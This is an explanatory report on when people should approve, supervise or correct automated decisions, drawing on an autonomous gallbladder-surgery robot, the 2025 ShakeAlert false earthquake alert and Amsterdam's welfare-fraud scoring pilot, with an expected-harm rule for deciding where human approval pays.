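# Keeping human judgement in critical decisions in robotic surgery, disaster warnings and city administration

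## Background: what automated systems decide and where people stand

Human oversight of automated systems means the arrangements by which people approve, stop or correct software's decisions. It matters most when software moves an instrument inside a body, warns a whole region of danger, or selects a citizen's file for investigation. Surgery, public warning and city administration have automated to different degrees. Robots take part in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, but a surgeon controls every movement they make, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), a radio interview with the medical roboticist Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University. Earthquake warning software already sends alerts to the public without human approval. City governments have mostly tried an approach in between, in which software sorts cases and officials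 decide them.

### Three decisions

Krieger's group trained a robot to perform the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to find the artery and the bile duct, place three clips on each, and cut between the clips. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that it succeeded without human intervention on all eight gallbladders in the test, which came from dead pigs and had not been used in training. The robot decided which tube to clip, where to place the clip, when to cut, and whether its last movement needed correcting. A video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page shows the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once before the software redirects it to one. People loaded the clips and changed the tools. A surgeon could also stop the robot at any point and finish by hand, though this would not undo a cut it had already made. Krieger told Science Friday that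 the team ran the robot slowly to leave time for a surgeon to step in.

On the morning of 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and California received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. The warning came from ShakeAlert, the early warning system of the United States Geological Survey (USGS), whose software had attributed signals from five seismometers to an earthquake of that size. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026) traced three of the signals to faulty communications, one to a broken instrument and one to local noise. The cancellation notice, carried by 2 News Nevada (2025), gave the warning's delivery time as 8:06 a.m. People could intervene only after the warning had gone out. USGS cancelled it quickly, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported, but could not undo anything people had already done in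 response.

In a 2023 pilot, Amsterdam ran welfare applications through Smart Check, a model that gave each one a risk score based on 15 pieces of information. A score above 0.56 sent the application to investigators, as the newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025). Investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, but the score itself did not reject anyone. The entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes three human steps after the flag: one employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, made the final decision. These employees could still change the outcome, but the model had already determined which applications were flagged as suspicious before any of them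 opened a file.

### Advising, selecting and acting

Software that advises gives information or a recommendation to a person who is deciding the case anyway, as a program would if it outlined a tumour on the surgeon's screen. Software that selects determines which cases get human attention. Software that acts carries out the decision itself, as the robot did when it cut and ShakeAlert did when it issued the warning.

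Advice and selection are easy to confuse. Amsterdam's register entry describes Smart Check as purely advisory, with no automated decision-making, which is right for the benefit itself, since an official decided whether to grant it. But the model also selected files, because every application went through it and the resulting label determined which department handled the application next. This selection limits which errors a reviewer can catch. An enforcement officer who reads the flagged files can correct a wrong flag, but does not normally see the files that the model wrongly let through. For those, Amsterdam relied on its ordinary benefits staff, who could still pass an unflagged application to the investigators if they noticed something that concerned them.

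The same code can be part of a system that advises or one that acts, depending on where its output goes. If ShakeAlert's detections went only to a duty seismologist's screen, they would be advice. The system acts because it is connected to millions of phones.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in automated decisions refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts.

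- A human is in the loop when the system proposes and a person must approve before anything happens. Smart Check worked this way: no investigation began until an employee agreed that the case deserved one.
- A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The surgeon supervising Krieger's robot stands here.
- A human is out of the loop when the system acts alone, and people set its rules beforehand and review its actions afterwards. ShakeAlert's engineers had built in safeguards against false signals, and USGS investigated once those had failed.

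In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on power grids and other critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) consider the distinction between being "in" and "on" the loop the crucial one. A decision requires the approval of a person in the loop, while a supervisor on the loop can override it. They add a further mode, human in command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for calling in a human. Such limits can accompany any of the three positions, so we cannot infer from them where a person stands at the moment of decision.

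Sharma and Pursiainen also point out that one installation may run several modes at once or switch between them. Surgery is moving towards such mixed systems. Krieger mentions a camera system, recently approved by the American regulator, that follows an operation by itself while the surgeon moves the instruments. In such cases, one has to ask whether a human is in the loop for each function rather than for the robot as a whole.

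A person's position alone also doesn't show how much they can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow an idea from computability theory and model the machine as a program that pauses at certain points to query an outside source, in this case a human. They then classify arrangements by how the human's answer can affect the result. In trivial monitoring, the human can only halt the program. In an endpoint action, the program hands over once, at the end, and the human's answer becomes the output. In involved interaction, work passes back and forth with no fixed number of exchanges.

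Their example is a route planner, which can work in three ways. It can suggest a single route, which the driver takes or ignores. It can offer the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable routes and leave the final choice to the driver. Or the driver can tell it "I want to visit my sibling", answer its questions, and perhaps end up taking a train or going another day.

This sorting does not match the loop positions, since a person in the loop can have less control than a person on it. The driver offered a single route is in the loop, because nothing happens without the driver's approval, but can only accept or reject the route. The same is true of an official who can only approve or reject a proposed decision on a screen. The surgeon beside Krieger's robot is only on the loop but can take over the instruments. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study,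 describes how the surgeon can also correct the robot with spoken commands. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each exchange gives the person another chance to notice a fault before the final output. But they also note that the more points at which a person can intervene, the harder it is to predict what the combined system will do or to explain afterwards what it did.

### Critical decisions, automation bias and fallbacks

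A critical decision is one that can cause death, injury, loss of livelihood or loss of rights, and is hard to undo. Most automated steps do not meet this definition and need less scrutiny. Cutting a bile duct does meet it, and so does refusing a welfare application, since the applicant may have nothing else to live on. A flag that starts an investigation is harder to classify. It takes nothing away by itself, but it exposes the applicant to a process that Lighthouse Reports calls stressful and sometimes traumatising, and that can end in a refusal. For earthquake alerts, the most serious error is failing to warn people before the shaking, because a later warning is useless.

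Having a person review a critical decision helps only if that person checks the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. An Amsterdam employee would show this bias by treating the label "worthy of investigation" as a finding and reading the file to confirm it. The city knew of this risk. Its register entry names automation bias and lists work instructions and staff training as precautions, but there is no evidence yet that they worked.

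A fallback is what the system does by default when no person responds or the connection fails. The false alert in Nevada shows why designers have to choose it deliberately. Communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned, and the software treated the garbled data as ground motion instead of discarding it. In a benefits office, designers have to decide whether an application that nobody reviews is paid, refused or left waiting, and each option harms different people. A surgical robot can hold still, but a patient who is bleeding cannot wait indefinitely for someone to take the controls. Industrial engineers faced this problem long ago. A process that is simple and cheap to shut down can shut itself down, while an aircraft in the air has to be kept stable.

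### Bainbridge's ironies

That last contrast comes from Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by a psychologist at University College London that explains why operators may be badly placed to step in when an automated system needs help. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly the rare and difficult cases. Meanwhile, the operator loses the practice that routine work provided. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching may be inexperienced by the time they take over. Operators also lose their knowledge of the process and their sense of its current state. Those who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that sense, but someone called in by an alarm does not have the time. Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies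 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

She therefore recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Alarms should monitor for rare events. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

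Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, and she argued from other people's studies without running an experiment of her own. Her argument applies uncomfortably well to surgery. Krieger hopes that surgeons who tire late in the day could watch the robot do parts of an operation and step in if necessary, but Bainbridge argues that whoever takes over when something goes wrong needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Her argument applies less closely to a benefits office. She notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and Amsterdam's investigators handled flagged files every day. The skill they risked losing was spotting doubtful applications among ordinary ones, which the model had taken over.

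### Three positions on human approval

People disagree about what requiring human approval achieves, though few dispute that somebody should be responsible for these systems. There are three common positions.

One position is that human approval is indispensable. Sharma and Pursiainen want a person to take control of high-consequence decisions before anything is carried out, because an error may do major physical, social or environmental harm. They argue that systems trained on past data cope with ordinary variation but may behave unpredictably in a really new situation, while people are better at reading context and weighing values. They grant that stress and information overload also degrade human judgement. Krieger's rule for surgery, "Always surgeon supervision", is related but weaker, since a supervisor does not have to approve each cut.

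Others think human approval is often a false comfort. Chiodo and colleagues cite Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies generally fail to fix the basic flaws of controversial government algorithms, while making them look legitimate and protecting vendors and agencies from being held to account. They also cite Elish, who in 2019 described the human in such a system as a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame in a crash, so that a possibly faulty machine can stay in service. Chiodo and colleagues want oversight to be designed better and do not conclude that it is useless. They also want the law to stop making scapegoats of people who had no real control.

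The remaining position is that in some tasks a human step leads to deaths. Bainbridge takes this position on failures that develop within a few seconds, giving a pressurised water reactor as an example. She argues that such failures need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that if one is impossible to build and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Applied to earthquakes, the argument is that every second spent on approval reduces the time people have to take cover. In line with this argument, USGS responded to its false alert by announcing changes to how the software recognises false triggers, while keeping the requirement for extremely rapid detection and delivery.

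These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the same people can hold different ones for different tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen, who insist on human approval for high-consequence decisions, leave the millisecond balancing of a power grid to the machine, provided that its safeguards are sound. The hard cases are decisions with serious consequences that must be made quickly, where there are reasons both to require a person and to leave one out.

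## Deciding which decisions a person must approve

A robot or a benefits office makes many decisions that differ in speed and harm, so nobody can settle the hard cases for the whole system at once. The designer should first list all the decisions, including those that software makes by selecting, such as which applications no investigator sees, and those it makes by default, such as what happens to a payment while a file waits. The same output may need several entries because its importance can depend on its use. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, gives the example of a date, which has ordinary operational importance in a search index but is legally critical when it determines a filing deadline.

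### An inventory of decisions

For each decision, the designer records how much time there is to make it, how much harm a wrong choice would do, whether anyone can undo it, how often it occurs, and what information a reviewer would have that the machine lacks. The table gives rough estimates for eight decisions to illustrate the method. A hospital, warning centre or city would replace them with its own measurements.

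| Decision | Decision window | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | How often | What a reviewer may know that the machine does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cuts the bile duct or artery | Minutes, if the patient is stable | Severe injury | No, though surgeons may repair some damage | Twice per gallbladder removal | The patient's history and unusual anatomy |
| Robot responds to sudden bleeding | Seconds | Severe blood loss | Partly | Rarely | How similar bleeds behaved in past operations |
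| Robot moves the camera | Seconds | A briefly lost view | Yes | Constantly | What the surgeon wants to see next |
| Software sends an earthquake alert | Seconds | Fright and disruption; if it sends none, injuries | No | Rarely | Almost nothing in the time available |
| Software sends a flood warning | Hours | Needless evacuation; if it sends none, people trapped | Partly | A few times a season | Blocked roads, weak embankments |
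| Software flags a welfare application | Days | A stressful investigation | The flag, but not the stress | Daily | The applicant's explanation |
| Software suspends a benefit | Days, until the next payment | No money for food or rent | The payment, but not an eviction | Daily | Recent changes missing from the records |
| Software issues a parking fine | Weeks | Lost money, possibly debt | Mostly, by refund | Hundreds a day | An emergency, a misread number plate |

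Designers can easily neglect the last column. A reviewer who sees only the data the software has already processed can repeat its calculation but has little basis for disagreeing with it. A caseworker who can phone the applicant has a much stronger basis for disagreeing.

Some decisions, such as moving the surgical camera, are not critical and need no approval or further analysis. For the fastest decisions, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automating software development and defence, proposes dividing the time available for the decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is less than one, nobody can approve each action in time, and the designer has to choose between letting the system act without approval and not automating the decision. The paper also suggests that an inventory of decisions record whether an independent test can verify the output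 and whether an adversary can manipulate the inputs.

Canada's federal government uses a similar assessment to decide where officials must be involved. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels, from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and perpetual ones. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Departments determine the level with the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose 65 risk questions cover rights, health, economic interests and how long the effects last. The levels reflect how much harm a decision could do, but not how much of that harm an official would prevent, so an official who misses most errors still meets the requirement for a human decision.

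### The approval rule

Suppose that a system's proposal is wrong with probability p, and that carrying out a wrong proposal does harm H. Without human approval, the expected harm is p·H. If a reviewer catches a fraction d of the wrong proposals, the expected harm falls to p·(1 − d)·H, so requiring approval reduces it by p·d·H.

It also has costs. When the proposal is right, which happens with probability 1 − p, the reviewer may block it anyway. This happens at the wrongful override rate b and does harm M. Otherwise the right action goes ahead, but late, and the delay causes a loss L. The reviewer's time costs c in every case. Approval before action pays when

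p·d·H > (1 − p)·[b·M + (1 − b)·L] + c

The rule assumes that stopping a wrong action prevents all of its harm and that delaying a wrong action costs nothing.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected-value reasoning of this kind to choose between a person and a machine for detecting faults, based on how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The simplest version is the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies to human review. Under this model, a person should check an output if the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review as a share of the loss it would prevent. A 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss, but not one that costs 40%.

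That version assumes a reviewer who is always right and answers immediately. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, also count the reviewer's errors. They show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. In their test, the model was right on about 93% of those cases, so a reviewer with 90% accuracy made the results worse.

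### Two illustrative cases

The numbers in both cases are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. In the first case, software proposes suspending people's benefits. One proposal in ten is wrong (p = 0.10), and a wrongful suspension does 1,000 units of harm (H). The reviewer catches half of the wrong proposals (d = 0.5) and blocks 5% of the right ones (b = 0.05). Blocking a justified suspension does 200 units of harm (M) because the city keeps paying someone who is not entitled to the money. Delaying one does 20 units (L), and each review adds 10 (c).

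- Saving: 0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50
- Cost: 0.90 × (0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 20) + 10 = 36.1

Review barely reduces the number of errors. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer corrects 50 errors and introduces 45 by blocking justified suspensions. Review is still worthwhile, but only because a wrongful suspension does five times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. If the catch rate falls to 0.3, the saving drops to 30 and review is no longer worthwhile. The break-even catch rate is about 0.36, so a city needs to know its reviewers' actual rate. It can measure this by planting known errors among their files.

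If officials approve every case without reading it, the review prevents nothing and still adds 28 units of delay and staff time to each case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that a system whose decisions are approved this way has more autonomy in practice than its written policy states.

The value of H deserves the most thought. The Sunday Times' *Child grant reviews leave mothers stranded as payments dry up for months* (2026) describes how suspensions affected families during a nationwide review of South African child support grants. When the money did not arrive, Zinzi Mgqoboka, an intern who earned 3,500 rand a month, learned that her two daughters' grants had stopped. At the end of July she had received nothing since June and was considering a move to cheaper accommodation. Another mother had gone four months without grants for three of her children.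 Back payments would not undo a forced move. The harm also grows with each missed payment, so a single value of H can only be an average.

The second case is an alert that loses nearly all its value within seconds. One alert in a hundred is false (p = 0.01), and a false alert does 10 units of harm (H). Blocking a correct alert does 100 units of harm (M), and delaying it for approval does 95 (L). The reviewer is excellent, with a catch rate of 0.9 and a wrongful override rate of 0.05, and works for free (c = 0).

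- Saving: 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09
- Cost: 0.99 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 95) + 0 = 94.3

Waiting for review does about a thousand times as much harm as it prevents, and it would still do more harm than good with better reviewers. Even a perfect reviewer would be worth the wait only if more than nine in ten alerts were false. With the original reviewer, waiting would be worthwhile only if a false alert did about a hundred times as much harm as a missing one. The result depends on L, which would be much lower for people far from the epicentre because the seismic waves reach them later.

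### When the reviewer does not answer

L is a single number in the rule, but losses usually grow while the system waits, and the reviewer may never answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) model both problems. For each moment the answer could arrive, they take the expected quality of the decision, subtract the loss caused by waiting, and weight the result by the probability that the answer arrives then.

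Their model grew out of failures at the University of Southern California, where software assistants called Fridays managed researchers' meetings. At first, a Friday that needed its user's decision waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then introduced a five-minute limit, after which the Friday decided for itself, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third option was to postpone the meeting, which caused a small disruption but gave the user more time to reply. However, one assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

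Some critical decisions allow a similar postponement. A robot can hold still before a cut if the patient is stable, and a city can keep paying a benefit while an official reads the file. The fallback should protect the person who would otherwise bear the loss. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* describes a New Zealand case in which it harmed benefit recipients instead. A new law required some recipients to reconfirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The ministry fell behind with the paperwork, and some recipients wrongly lost their payments as a result.

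### Other forms of oversight

If requiring approval before action is not worthwhile, a person can instead review the action afterwards, which removes the loss from delay. This suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as parking fines, because a refund makes up for most of the harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for this reason. But later review works only if someone can find the errors. The New Zealand ministry repaid the people affected, but could not say how many there were or how long they had gone without money, because the information was scattered across individual client files.

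Another option is to let the system act unless someone vetoes the action, an arrangement called having a human on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) calls the person's role here corrective, because the process reaches a decision even if the person does nothing. A city could notify the claimant and a caseworker of each planned suspension two weeks before the payment date, and go ahead only if neither objects. The delay does little harm if the notice comes early enough. But silence can mean either agreement or that nobody read the message, and the system treats both as permission. A veto therefore works better for a surgeon who is already watching the instruments than for an official with many messages to read.

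A designer can also send only the uncertain cases to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does this with two thresholds. The software accepts cases above the upper threshold and rejects those below the lower one, and people decide the cases in between. The designer sets the thresholds so that reviewers don't get more cases than they can handle.

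Yu and colleagues show why the thresholds should also reflect how serious each kind of error is. Their software predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They set the penalty for a missed warm day at 100 times that of a review, and for a false alarm at three times. If the reviewer is always right, the software should send a day it considers safe to review when the chance of error exceeds 1%, but a day it considers dangerous only when that chance exceeds 33%. On 1,208 test days, a simple rule based on the model's confidence sent 31% of days to review and had an average penalty equivalent to 0.416 reviews a day. A fully automatic version, tuned to the same penalties, averaged 0.596. A more elaborate estimate of the risk ranked the errors slightly better than confidence did, but it sent 44% of days to review and averaged 0.567.

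Selective review misses the cases in which the software is confident but wrong. This is most likely to matter when conditions differ from those in the training data. Yu and colleagues therefore added a check that treats unfamiliar cases as risky. At ten other river stations, the check flagged every case, so the reviewer had to decide them all. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only on the assumption that the reviewer made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

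In practice, reviewers have a queue, so checking one draft delays the other tasks. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay against checking a draft, and concludes that drafts below a certain risk are not worth checking. In the approval rule, each additional file sent to a busy office raises L for all the others.

The last option is to forbid automating the decision. This makes sense if a wrong action would be catastrophic, nobody could review it in time, and no reliable automatic response exists. But people who decide alone also make mistakes and take time. Before forbidding automation, the designer should compare the results of people deciding alone with those of the automated system, as in Sheridan and Parasuraman's method. The approval rule cannot be used for this comparison because it covers only cases in which the software makes the proposal.

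### Where the rule fails

The rule adds up harms that fall on different people. In the benefit case, a family bears H, while taxpayers bear M and L. Setting H at 1,000 and M at 200 assumes that one wrongful suspension is as bad as wrongly blocking five suspensions. Measurement cannot establish this ratio because it is a political choice, and the city should say so when it publishes the ratio. Where the evidence does not support estimating harms in money, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends sorting errors into classes of severity and reporting how often each class occurs.

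Some rights should be kept out of the calculation. If claimants have a right to be heard before they lose their income, the office cannot skip the hearing because its staff are expensive. The same paper proves that a system can fail completely on a critical requirement and still have a higher weighted average than a system that does moderately well on everything. It therefore sets a maximum error rate for each critical requirement, which a system must meet whatever its average. A designer can treat rights the same way, first excluding every arrangement that violates them and then applying the approval rule to the rest. Legal bans on fully automated decisions also exclude arrangements before the rule is applied.

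Designers often do not know p, and their guesses can be far off. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped the child benefit of parents who appeared from its travel data to have emigrated. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, citing figures from The Guardian, reports that 17,048 of the 23,794 parents were entitled to the money. Just over 1,100 were not, and more than 5,500 cases were still open. This puts p at 0.72 or higher. With the other numbers from the benefit case, review would save 360 units per case at a cost of about 18, and would be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught one error in 35.

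Tests without errors also prove less than they seem to. After n independent cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that it therefore takes about 2,995 error-free cases to show that the error rate is below one in a thousand. More are needed if the cases resemble one another. For the eight gallbladders on which Krieger's robot succeeded, the same formula gives an upper limit of 31%.

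Canada's assessment tool handles this kind of ignorance badly. Departments are meant to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so gaps in their knowledge can lower a system's impact level. A more cautious approach is to calculate the error rate, p, above which review is worthwhile. In the benefit case this is about 7%, so the city should keep its reviewers unless it has evidence that the error rate is lower.

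Finally, the rule treats each case separately, but a single fault can cause thousands of wrong decisions at once. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports that Britain's National Audit Office found HMRC had dropped its checks against PAYE payroll records because it lacked experienced staff. Such records can show that a parent supposedly living abroad still earns a wage in Britain. Without them, an official who reads one file at a time sees the same faulty travel data as the software and may approve one wrong suspension after another, even if that official is good at catching ordinary errors. A person should therefore approve the data source and the selection rule before the first suspension. The office can also limit the number of suspensions per day and stop the whole run if an unusually high share of the first appeals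 succeed.

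## What surgical robots can do without a surgeon

Surgical robots are graded from 0 to 5 by their level of autonomy, which determines how much of an operation the surgeon performs, approves or only watches. Engineers took the idea from self-driving vehicles. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022), the surgical scale simplifies an international guideline that divides a system's work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. At higher levels, the machine takes over more of these functions.

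### The scale from 0 to 5

The definitions in the table come from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing, because there is no robot | Everything | Hand-held keyhole instruments |
| 1: robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's hands, and may filter out tremor or restrict movement | Controls every movement | da Vinci |
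| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed task | Chooses the task and supplies the settings | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Selects or revises the plan, then supervises | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery |
| 4: high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan, supervises, and can step in | None in the review |
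| 5: full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole operation without approval | Can step in, but the robot does not need it | None in the review |

Lee and colleagues searched the databases of the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and December 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. Only 19 had clinical test data in their files, but these included all three level 3 robots and three of the four at level 2.

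These figures describe the market at the end of 2023, so they leave out later approvals, apparently including the self-steering camera that Krieger mentioned in 2025. They also count models rather than operations. Surgeons used the da Vinci in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to company figures in Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. The share of robotic operations at level 1 is therefore probably higher than 86%.

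Papers differ in the level of autonomy they assign to the same surgical robots. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026) puts most commercial systems at level 0, apparently because it counts a robot that only follows the surgeon's hands as having no autonomy. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the eye at level 4, because they remove tissue without anyone holding the instrument. Under Lee and colleagues' definitions, the bone-milling TSolution One is at level 3, and a laser that carries out the surgeon's settings would only reach level 2. A claim that a robot operates at level 4 therefore means little unless the reader knows who made the plan.

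The levels do not correspond neatly to positions in the loop either. With a level 3 robot, the surgeon is in the loop while approving the plan and on the loop once the robot starts cutting. The same is true at level 4, except that the robot chooses among the possible plans before the surgeon sees one.

### What a level 3 robot decides

The TSolution One's planning software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon can revise the plan before approving it. The robot then prepares the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from a prostate and, once the surgeon has settled the plan, positions the needle guide and needle stopper. The ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants and adjusts to the patient's movements. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) describes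 level 3 systems as able to suture or manipulate tissue by themselves, but none of these three robots does either.

Human approval suits this kind of robot. The plan is ready before the cutting starts, so a careful check takes little time, and the surgeon may know things about the patient that the scan does not show. Lee and colleagues note that current level 2 and level 3 robots limit risk by leaving the surgeon to decide which actions the robot carries out, but they doubt that this will be enough at higher levels.

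They also warn that danger depends on the procedure, so a robot's level of autonomy does not measure it. For example, a hair transplant robot is at level 3, while a surgeon using a level 1 robot may be working next to a major artery.

Approving a plan in advance only works if the anatomy stays roughly as it was when the software made the plan. Bone mostly does, but a gallbladder changes shape whenever an instrument pulls on it, so nobody can approve the exact path of the scissors beforehand. A robot that operates on soft tissue therefore has to make many of its decisions during the operation.

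### How SRT-H plans and moves

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins system that clipped and cut the eight pig gallbladders, makes such decisions with two neural networks. One plans in words and the other turns the words into movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* and the project page by Kim and colleagues describe the cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the planner processes the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical field.
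2. It produces a task instruction, such as "grab gallbladder", a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that indicates whether a correction is necessary.
3. The flag determines which of the two instructions goes to the movement network. If the flag is on, the correction replaces the task.
4. The movement network combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of motion.

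*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists all 17 tasks that the planner works through in a fixed order. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder with its forceps and pulls it to expose two tubes. On the left tube, usually the duct that carries bile, it places one clip at the bottom, a second close to it and a third at the top, then cuts the tube. After each clip and after the cut, the instrument returns to its starting position so that a person can load a new clip or change the tool. The robot then repeats these eight tasks, four actions and four returns, on the right tube, usually the artery. The two cuts are the only tasks that nobody can undo.

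### How it learned to correct itself

The team trained both networks by imitation. Hansen and colleagues describe more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in total. A person at the console performed each task many times on the same tissue before moving on to the next. To keep the tissue intact, the operator used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, making the real cut only in the last repetition. For the other repetitions, the team calculated the final closing of the scissors and added it to the movement data.

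In about 5,155 of the demonstrations, the person deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, for example beside the gallbladder after a missed grasp, and then showed how to get back to the task. During training, the correction flag was on for these demonstrations and off for the others. In one video of the trained system on the project page, the clip applier overshoots the tube, the planner issues a correction, and the instrument moves back.

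When tested alone, the planner chose the right next task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed in every operation because a wrong correction usually does little harm. The instrument moves a short distance in the wrong direction, and the planner issues a new instruction three seconds later, although this does not help if the error is a cut.

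According to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants without clinical roles recorded the demonstrations used to train SRT-H, after a surgical resident had trained them. One of them recorded about 94%. SRT-H therefore learned mostly one person's technique for a well-defined sequence of movements, not how an experienced surgeon decides that an operation is going badly. Press coverage has overstated the part surgeons played in this training. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*, for example, refers to videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons removing gallbladders.

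People also made some of the most important decisions before the recording began. They dissected the tissue around the two tubes until both were clearly visible, which surgeons call the critical view of safety. They excluded about 10% of the tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. In a patient, somebody has to recognise such anatomy before anyone places a clip. Other groups are automating more of the procedure. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stretches the gallbladder with one arm and dissects it with the other, following the boundary that its software detects. Its developers also tested it on organs from dead pigs.

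### What eight gallbladders show

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight gallbladders. The team also compared it with an expert surgeon, using instruments modified so that both could work on the same tissue without cutting it. The robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but took nearly 41% longer.

Eight successes give little information about how often the robot would fail. If it fails in a share f of operations, the probability of eight successes in a row is (1 − f)^8. For a robot that fails in one operation in ten, this is 0.9^8, or 43%. The probability drops to 5% only when f reaches 31%, which is the upper limit given earlier.

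Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 cases without a failure, about 375 times as many as the team tested. Even that rate might not be good enough. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so one failure in 1,000 would mean about 750 failed operations a year.

The 136 tasks the robot completed are not independent trials, because the tasks within each of the eight operations share the same tissue, camera position and lighting. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, every additional task is also another opportunity to fail. If each of the 17 tasks in an operation succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 84% of operations would succeed. For 95% of operations to succeed, each task would have to succeed 99.7% of the time.

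The calculation also wrongly assumes that the test resembled the operations in which surgeons would use the robot. The organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and no patient could develop complications. In one trial the team added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well. This shows that it can cope with a different colour in the image, but not that it can find a bleeding vessel as blood covers the view.

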